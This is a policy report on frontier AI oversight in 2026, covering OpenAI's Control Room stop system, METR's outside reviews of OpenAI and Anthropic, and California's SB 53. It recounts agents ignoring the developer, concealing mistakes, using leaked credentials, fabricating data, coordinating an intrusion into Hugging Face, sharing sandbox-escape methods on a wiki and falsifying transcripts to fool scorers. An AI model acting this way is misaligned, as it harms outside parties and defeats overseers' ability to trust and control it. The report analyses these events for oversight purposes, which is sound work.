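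OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system, also called Control Room, that carries out the stops. It tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A job needs permission each time it requests more output from a model. To stop a job, a monitor sends its identification number to Control Room, and the job's next request fails. The delay arises because the system keeps recent permissions in temporary storage, so a job can briefly keep using an old one (凤凰网, *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, 2026). If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, every job that depends on it loses permission. The system covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. Models that customers use have separate emergency controls.

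Under the August rules, up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause, and the 35-second stop would add about 1% to an hour's delay. The speed of the stop matters more in the more serious cases, because the monitors can now suspend a job themselves and July's agents did a great deal of damage in a few hours. Control Room stops only the model, so a program that an agent has already started on another company's server may keep running after the agent stops.

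### Who decides at OpenAI

The *Preparedness Framework* gives the Safety Advisory Group the task of recommending which safeguards a dangerous capability requires. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The September guidelines add people with different powers:

| Who | What they decide or do |
|---|---|
| Training team | Writes the safety case and answers the dissent report |
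| Author of the dissent report | Looks for holes and estimates the risk separately |
| Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist | Can each veto a training run |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards |
| OpenAI's leadership | Approves or rejects those recommendations |
| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees leadership's decisions and can read the safety cases |
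| On-call responders and automatic monitors | Pause a run that is under way |

The head of safety gains the most from this. Leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, but under the guidelines one reviewer's veto is enough to stop a run. The board committee gains access to the argument behind a decision as well as the result. It could still influence a run only by reading the case before the run begins, and the guidelines do not require its approval.

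### Six more incidents and a German wiki

OpenAI disclosed six further incidents on 16 September, all involving unreleased models or models in training. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes them. One involved the summaries that an agent writes for itself when its context window fills up. A model from the Astra family added instructions to 27 of them, including some to ignore messages from the developer. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself instructions to conceal mistakes and invent missing data. Another model, asked about company earnings, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for leaked access keys. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model found and used one, then made up the figures when it still could not get them.

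In two of the other cases, agents uploaded files to public websites. Some did this to get a web address to cite, and others to share a spreadsheet with fellow agents despite instructions to work only with local files. In the sixth case, agents exchanged requests and answers through the internal store also involved in the July intrusion. These incidents did much less damage than the intrusion, but several also involved agents looking for credentials and passing information through places where it did not belong.

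OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases as behaviour observed in the previous six months. The earliest dated from October 2025, so OpenAI either discovered it months later or counted the six months loosely. Under the new framework, any employee can report a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a small investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which generally involve outside parties, take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership.

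OpenAI had announced the framework eleven days earlier, under pressure. On 4 September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German website for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in ten years. From 24 May, the agents added roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. They shared answers to timed research tasks and methods for escaping their sandboxes, and tried to predict later questions. A volunteer moderator noticed in June and began deleting the posts, so the agents created backup pages.

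The researchers also found visits from OpenAI's own network, in a pattern that looked like a person reading the site. The visits began on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. Somebody at OpenAI had probably seen the wiki six days before the alert of 27 June. On 5 September, about eleven weeks after the visits began, the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

OpenAI replied that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and reported it in research publications. It had handled the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident, with a security team and public disclosure, but regarded the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already documented. This explains OpenAI's silence about the wiki but does not excuse it, because a research publication was of no use to the moderator who had to clean up after someone else's experiment. In a letter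 of 9 September to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) described a more extensive effort to evade safeguards than OpenAI had previously disclosed, and objected to reported limits on independent auditing.

The new framework would only partly prevent a repeat. It removes the old distinction by letting employees report misalignment that does not look like a security problem. But a case like the wiki involves an outside party and would probably go on the slow track, which has no fixed deadline. OpenAI says it may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, which matters more than the final report to people whose website is filling up with agents' messages.

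### Should a company accept its own safety case?

OpenAI's training team writes the safety case, its executives accept it and its staff enforce it. All of them work for a company that loses time and money when a run stops. Two of the three reviewers named in the guidelines also lead research. The single veto reduces this problem, as long as the head of safety can use it without serious repercussions. The dissent report also depends on having an author who is not afraid of the consequences.

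Three former employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, doubt that OpenAI's staff still feel this free to speak. In October, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, they wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. Wang had helped to lead the safety cases programme. The three deny leaking information to the press or exceeding their mandates in dealing with outsiders, and they argue that the abrupt dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in the dispute, and their letter cannot establish how the remaining staff feel. Still, if staff do keep their concerns to themselves, the dissent reports will look more reassuring than they should.

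They also warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning. A safety case that relies on such monitoring would then weaken with each generation of models, and employees would be best placed to notice the problem and would have to raise it.

A practical counterargument is that only OpenAI has the necessary knowledge, because only it can study its unreleased models, their training and the complete logs. Hugging Face had records of the July attack but still could not tell whose agents were responsible. An outside authority would also be too slow to decide at three in the morning whether to stop a run.

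The argument is sound for emergency stops but weaker for deciding whether to accept a safety case. The company's superior knowledge is a good reason for it to write the case, but doesn't justify making it the only judge. In June and July, OpenAI had the relevant knowledge, but its decision-makers did not use it. On the wiki, an outside volunteer noticed the agents, and independent researchers reconstructed what happened from the public edit history. The nuclear example also shows that an inspector can judge a case without knowing the system as well as the case's author does. The inspector has to understand enough to see which evidence is missing, and must be able to refuse permission until it is provided.

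OpenAI accepts part of this. Its guidelines would give auditors enough access to check a safety case, and Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to employees' access. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models and support independent assessments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments support outside reviewers and consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with future rules. Korbak and his co-authors ask OpenAI to keep its promise to the auditors.

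Different parties could decide when to stop and when to restart. A stop has to happen within minutes, and a mistaken one only wastes some computing time, so OpenAI's staff and monitors should be able to order it on their own. A restart can usually wait. The September pause lasted eleven days, which would have been long enough for an outside reviewer with good access to read a safety case and send it back with questions. OpenAI's guidelines would allow an auditor to read the safety case, but not to delay the restart until those questions were answered.

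## Outside reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic by METR

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026. At OpenAI, it worked with Redwood Research to reconstruct what the agents did in the July intrusion. At Anthropic, it assessed the company's written argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR needed the companies' permission to do this work, and each company kept some control over what METR published.

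### Six days at OpenAI

The Decoder reported that in late July METR proposed that AI companies log incidents in which agents clearly violate their developers' intentions and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. OpenAI agreed to an investigation on 29 July, and Wijk and two colleagues began that evening. They expected to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

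OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had hidden what they did or worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the ExploitGym test had encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The researchers did not examine the questions most relevant to deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume testing: how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs would work.

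On their first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. Some transcripts were in both sets, so the total was about 1,300. Ryan Greenblatt, the team's member from Redwood, wrote that their understanding of what had happened and what the agents wanted "shifted greatly" on the last visit, according to Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. If OpenAI had not invited the team back a third time and given them more transcripts, they would have published a different account.

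To check how complete the final set was, the researchers picked 100 of the board's messages at random and searched the transcripts for where an agent wrote each one. They estimated that the set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

### An organised group of agents

The agents had organised themselves to a surprising degree. One directed hundreds of others and, while it was active, sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. The researchers looked at 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

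Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Several tried to crash the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would load in its place, even though they would almost certainly fail their task if this did not work. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try such experiments. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behavior. The team could not investigate this because training was out of scope.

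Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. They understood that the attack was outside their task: their instructions were to exploit the target only through one specified flaw, and any other approach would count as a failure. At least a fifth showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the automatic scorer rather than a person, though a method for faking a transcript works on human readers too. They did not try to disguise their reasoning, which makes it more plausible that a monitor reading it would have caught them.

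### What the investigators could not find out

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research model, which the investigators could not use. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but they could not rerun the model with one circumstance changed, which is the kind of experiment that OpenAI's September guidelines call for. They also could not test whether the agents would have done something worse given the opportunity.

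The three reviewers could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data when making a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to check the summary, suggested that it might have been too harsh because the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

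Sol had also been one of the attackers, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The researchers never caught it lying in its analysis but were not confident they would have noticed. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". Having an unrelated model read the transcripts as well would have been a useful check. OpenAI might not have wanted to send them to a competitor, but the team could have run an open model on OpenAI's machines, much as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

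OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited the team to thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The researchers could disclose that they had accepted redactions, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by those conclusions but admitted that, while drafting, they knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgment calls.

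The scale of the collaboration is well established, because the messages survive and the researchers could match most of them to the agents that wrote them. The researchers' explanation of why the agents acted as they did is less certain, because it relies more on Sol to select and summarize passages.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on 14 August 2026, covering February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from the next day, notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that a model with aims of its own causes a catastrophe, for example by misusing its access inside Anthropic.

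Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides this argument into eight claims, much like a safety case. One, about ability, is that the models probably cannot do much harm in secret. Several are about motives, where Anthropic considers the known forms of misalignment unlikely to do great harm and considers severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment very unlikely. Other claims are about safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxes, which would probably stop a model that tried to cause harm. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment.

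A catastrophe would require the motive, the ability and a failure of the safeguards together. Suppose, with invented and independent numbers, that the chance of a dangerous motive is 10%, the chance that the model is able to act on it in secret is 1%, and the chance that the safeguards fail is 50%:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

The total risk is low mainly because the current model has only a 1% chance of being able to act in secret. If that chance is 50% for the next model and nothing else changes, the total risk rises fiftyfold, to 2.5%.

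### Why METR agreed

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and used only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

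A model that cannot carry out a long secret plan is fairly safe whatever its motives. But this reassurance lasts only until a more capable model arrives, and Anthropic continues to build more capable models. Among the argument's weaknesses, Anthropic lists the possibility that its models have stronger covert abilities than it believes. METR's agreement depended mainly on those abilities being limited.

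The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the invented calculation, this might raise the chance that safeguards fail from 50% to 80%. The July risk would rise only from 0.05% to 0.08%, but the risk from the more capable model would rise from 2.5% to 4%. METR could therefore think less of the monitoring and still agree that the risk was low. Readers of the public version could not make the same correction until METR told them it was needed.

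METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it published a review of another part of Anthropic's previous risk report, on the automation of research (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR could only publish its opinion, whereas a British nuclear inspector can withhold permission on those grounds.

### The reviews side by side

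| | Investigation at OpenAI, August | Review of Anthropic's risk report, October |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What the reviewers could see | About 1,300 transcripts, the main message board and nine researchers who answered questions, but not the main model | The internal version of the risk report |
| What they could publish | Everything except non-public information that OpenAI removed | Whatever Anthropic did not veto or redact; it did neither |
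| What followed | OpenAI used the findings in its own analysis | METR's next reviews of Anthropic had much deeper access |

METR had better evidence in its review of OpenAI than in its review of Anthropic. At OpenAI, the reviewers could read what the agents wrote, which let them correct the company's first explanation of the agents' motive. The Anthropic review addressed a broader question, but the reviewers had only the company's own account to work from, so they could identify gaps in its argument but not resolve them. Neither company had to act on its review.

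Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, besides company managers, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body meant to keep the company to its public mission) may request a review but had not done so.

Even the prospect of outside review can be useful. In August, Anthropic went back through its records because it had to give transcripts to METR, and it found a set that its July search had missed. METR had not discovered anything at that point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the set contained a fourth intrusion into an outside organisation's systems, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

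### Deeper access and more redactions

On 15 October Anthropic announced new terms for METR. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools much like that of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), although it can still insist on some redactions. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need expertise in how tests of frontier models can go wrong, and they should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

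The first results, on 5 November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A finding like this, unlike general agreement that the risk is low, can change what a company must do next.

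Readers could check little of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The lightweight review in October had needed no redactions, which suggests that the public may have to take more of a reviewer's case on trust when the reviewer sees more.

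### Should outside review be compulsory?

Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI, which had every incentive to protect itself, chose its investigators and decided what they saw. Ajeya Cotra, one of those investigators, agreed that the public should not have to rely on companies to invite outsiders or share data voluntarily. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

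A legal duty would address these objections better than more generous invitations. The company with the most to hide could not decline a review, and no company could end a reviewer's access after a critical report. Reviewers would also worry less that criticism might deter the next company from working with them. A public authority would have to decide which questions and what period the review covers, and the company would have to preserve the original records and a usable copy of the model. At OpenAI, such a mandate would have covered the events of May and allowed experiments on the research model under tight security.

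Companies have good reasons for confidentiality, since some of the information would help attackers and some would help competitors build dangerous models sooner. These reasons justify restricting what the public sees, but not what the reviewer sees, and they don't require that the company alone decide what to redact. An authority that had read the full version could rule on disputed passages and act on evidence that nobody can publish.

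The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Reviewing OpenAI's intrusion took three outside researchers, and Gyges thinks METR has too few staff to oversee Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to turn down the audit. But equally strict rules for AI reviewers would exclude many of the few people who can do this work. A law could initially cover serious incidents and the most capable models, and require reviewers' ties to be published while more people train. Repeatable tests would also help, because people who couldn't design them may still be able to run them. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's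 policy chief, stressed both expertise and repeatable tests.

Compulsory review might also make people feel safer than they are, and an official certificate based on unreliable tests could be worse than none. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A company can report good scores on alignment tests without anyone knowing whether training has merely taught the model to pass them.

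In its October review, METR estimated the risk separately from assessing Anthropic's evidence, which suggests a way to limit this danger. A law could require reviewers to report both judgments and let the authority hold back a more capable model when the company's evidence is poor, even if the reviewers think the risk is probably low.

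## California's SB 53 and the incident it did not cover

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents. The law was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the state said the intrusion did not meet the law's reporting threshold, mainly because nobody had been physically hurt, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

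### Company rules with legal force

SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can penalise a company that breaks its own rules. The law sets no technical standards. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

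The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company decides what to promise on each, which gives it a reason to keep its promises vague. Under a framework that required the company to pause any test in which agents entered other parts of its network, OpenAI's decision of 27 June to let the run continue would have broken the law. The same decision would have been lawful if the framework required only that the company assess alerts about such activity.

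| What the company must provide | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Reviewed at least once a year; major changes published within 30 days, with reasons |
| Report on a new model, including its risk assessments | The public | By the time of release |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
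| Report of a critical safety incident | The same office, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a simpler release report, but only large developers face penalties. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

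The law also protects employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, but only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That might include OpenAI's on-call responders but not a researcher who happened to see agents leaving each other messages. Other employees have only the general protection of California labour law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter, so a warning can get past a manager who dismissed it.

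*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments, one of which removed contractors. SB 53 would therefore not have protected the staff of Irregular, the outside company that ran Anthropic's test environment, if they had reported that the environment was connected to the internet.

### Testing the intrusion against the definition

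Developers have to report only a "critical safety incident", and the law recognises four kinds.

| Key words of the statute | What happened in July | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if this "results in death or bodily injury" | The agents took code and credentials; nobody reported an injury | No |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The agents carried out a cyberattack, but no reported damage came close to the legal threshold | No |
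| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, but nobody was hurt | No |
| A model that "uses deceptive techniques" on its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring", in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Some agents falsified parts of their transcripts | Arguable |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's agents did the second and arguably the third, so the intrusion fell outside this category because of the scale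 of the harm. Property includes intangible property, so stolen code could count towards the billion dollars, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

Deception is the only one of the four kinds of incident that requires no actual harm. As far as the transcripts show, the agents that tampered with their records did so to fool the automatic scorer. Lawyers could dispute whether a scorer, which measures how well a model performs, is one of the developer's "controls".

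The law also exempts deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exemption probably does not apply. The last condition, that the deception demonstrate increased risk, is harder to judge because the law provides no test for it. Hundreds of agents organising an attack on another company is good evidence of increased risk, but the statute requires the deception itself to demonstrate that risk. A cautious company might have filed a report anyway, but the state's conclusion that none was due is a reasonable reading of the law.

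### How the definition became so narrow

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier models, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024. According to *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed the second bill to address opponents' concerns. They limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm, dropped independent audits planned from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of internal use confidential. But they also broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe, which the July 2025 draft had set at more than 100 deaths, according to an earlier committee analysis.

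If the law covered any "loss of control" of a frontier model, with or without an injury, OpenAI would probably have had to report the intrusion. But the law does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI might still have argued that it never lost control because it could have switched the agents off at any time.

The harm requirement conflicts with the law's stated purpose. Legislators wrote in the act's opening findings that timely reports should keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", but the law does not require a report of a loss of control until someone has been injured. Whether anyone gets hurt can also depend on where the agents end up. The same failure could have been far more dangerous in a hospital's network than on Hugging Face's servers.

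According to Pho, Wiener said after the intrusion that Newsom should have chosen the original, broader bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly, test them for safety and undergo annual outside audits (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). OpenAI could already shut its agents down in July but didn't know that it needed to. An audit might have helped more, if the auditor had looked at internal testing and noticed that the company had not connected its monitors to the evaluations. The veto of SB 1047 explains only part of the gap in SB 53, because legislators added the harm requirement to Wiener's second bill. Lobbying by the technology industry reportedly weakened that bill (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*).

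### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger security throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

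SB 53 already covers some of this work. Its definition of an incident is not limited to released models, and companies must say in an incident report whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI's amendment would close a gap, because a model early in its training might not yet have used enough computing power to count as a frontier model. But the harm requirement would have excluded the intrusion even if customers had been using the same models.

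OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident removes that obstacle. It covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would include the attack on Hugging Face and, very likely, the break-ins by Anthropic's models. The word "could" might also bring in some near misses. The definition would probably not cover the agents' takeover of a software store on 4 July, because the store belonged to OpenAI. It would probably also exclude the German wiki, since anyone could edit the site and the agents did not need to steal anything from it.

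The definition therefore fits the damage outsiders suffered better than the earlier warnings, which mattered more for prevention. OpenAI announced its responsibility for the intrusion a day after discovering it, so a 15-day deadline, which would have expired on 4 August, would not have led to earlier disclosure.

### The governor's order and the new bills

Newsom responded on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which refers to agents working "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat companies' security protocols. It directs state agencies to speed up two recent audit laws and to recommend, by 16 November, rules on compulsory outside review, auditors working inside companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that the order revived parts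 of the bill he had vetoed, including the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch".

As Moses notes, neither of the two audit laws requires a developer to hire an auditor, so they would not have forced OpenAI to accept one. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved reviewers, whose findings a court may consider if someone later sues the developer. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence from 2029.

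The agencies' recommendations, published on 18 November, go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the main ones. The state would write baseline safety standards itself. Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, report more incidents, and maintain verified procedures for shutting models down. The state could order them to use these procedures in an emergency.

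A shutdown order would have been little use in July without better reporting. The state didn't know about the agents' activity in May or June. Even after Hugging Face's public disclosure on 16 July, the state would not have known which company to order to stop. If a report of the 27 June finding had been on file, an official could have compared it with the disclosure and called OpenAI.

SB 53 does not make such a comparison easy. It lets the state share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not list companies under attack among the recipients. Hugging Face could have submitted its own account, since the report form is open to the public, but the office is required to review only developers' reports. Any new law should let officials warn a company that may be affected, without revealing the developer's secrets.

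Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators introduced several AI bills on the first day of the new session in December. One, the Assure Act, would put outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). California bills usually take effect the following January, and an earlier start generally requires a two-thirds vote. Congress could override some of these rules.

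### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have laws based on the same model as California's. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the shared focus of all three. New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and later aligned it with California's law. Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

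The three laws have nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, and all focus on the most severe harms. This similarity makes it easier for companies to comply, but it also means that the same intrusion would probably not have to be reported in New York or Illinois either.

If both states widened their definitions of a reportable incident, the differences between their deadlines could matter. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that New York requires reports within 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on how urgent the danger is. If both states had counted the finding of 27 June as a reportable incident, a report to New York would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. California would have allowed 15 days, which is too long when agents are still running,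 so its report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack.

CSIS also notes that New York's law lacks California's whistleblower protection. Unlike either state, Illinois will require large developers to undergo independent audits from 2028. California's legislators had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53.

### Checking what companies report

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Public bodies then check their claims. The report concludes that California needs better ways of evaluating models and fuller information about serious incidents, and that the state has to decide how to sort the information it receives.

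SB 53's provisions for checking what companies report are the weaker half of the law. An incident report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether the incident involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report, but SB 53 does not give the office the power to inspect a company's systems, demand its transcripts or question its staff.

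An honest report can still be wrong. OpenAI's first public statement misidentified the agents' main goal, and outside researchers corrected it only later. A report due on 4 August might well have contained the same mistake, and the law allows companies to correct a report but doesn't require them to. An official who relied on it might have advised other developers to protect their test answers, although the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the scorer.

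To check such an account, the state would need the original logs and people who can interpret them. It could start by requiring developers to preserve all relevant records as soon as they discover an incident, and to hand them over on request. SB 53 already requires companies to keep, for five years, unredacted copies of the documents they publish, but this does not cover an agent's transcripts. Finding the people may be harder. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

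The confidential summaries of internal risk could be useful when compared with incident reports. If OpenAI's spring summary had described the agents as working separately, a report of their message board would have shown that the assessment was out of date. Someone at the office would have to compare the two documents. The public cannot do so, because both are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Under the current definition of an incident, that summary could omit all the break-ins disclosed in 2026.

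### How much should companies report?

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 for leaving room to experiment and for responding to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. AEI similarly favors starting with transparency, arguing that detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. These are good arguments against telling developers which sandbox to use, but much weaker ones against wider incident reporting, which leaves that choice to the company and gives the state the evidence it would need for any later rule. The risk of agents breaking into other companies' systems is also no longer hypothetical.

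The volume of reports is a more serious problem, because a vital warning could easily get lost among hundreds of minor ones. About 8.2% of the runs in AISI's July exercise contained an unsanctioned action. If a developer ran 10,000 such tests and reported each affected run separately, the state would receive about 820 reports. Reading them at two hours each would take about 1,640 hours, most of one person's working year. Ordinary tests should produce fewer reports than a hacking exercise with open internet access, but a large developer runs far more than 10,000 tests.

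A narrower trigger would greatly reduce the number. Anthropic's first search found break-ins at outside organisations in about one in 23,500 test runs, and even a small office could investigate every case. But a rule limited to outside break-ins would again miss the warnings from May and June.

California could require separate, prompt reports when agents enter an outside system, take control of an internal one, or escape their sandbox and coordinate without permission. Companies could count lesser events in the quarterly summaries they already send. Repeated incidents involving the same models should also trigger a separate report, even if each incident looks minor. That rule would have required OpenAI to consider the events of late May, 27 June and 4 July together.

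Wider reporting duties might discourage companies from looking for problems, since they cannot report problems they have not found. SB 53 limits this risk by keeping reports confidential and penalising failure to report rather than the incident itself. But a report may reveal that a company broke its own safety framework, for which the attorney general can seek a penalty. Legislators could reduce penalties for violations that a company finds and reports promptly, and keep the full amount for those it conceals. They would also need to raise the maximum, because risking a $1 million penalty may be cheaper for a large developer than stopping an important training run to investigate.

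## United States federal control of releases and plans for agreed limits

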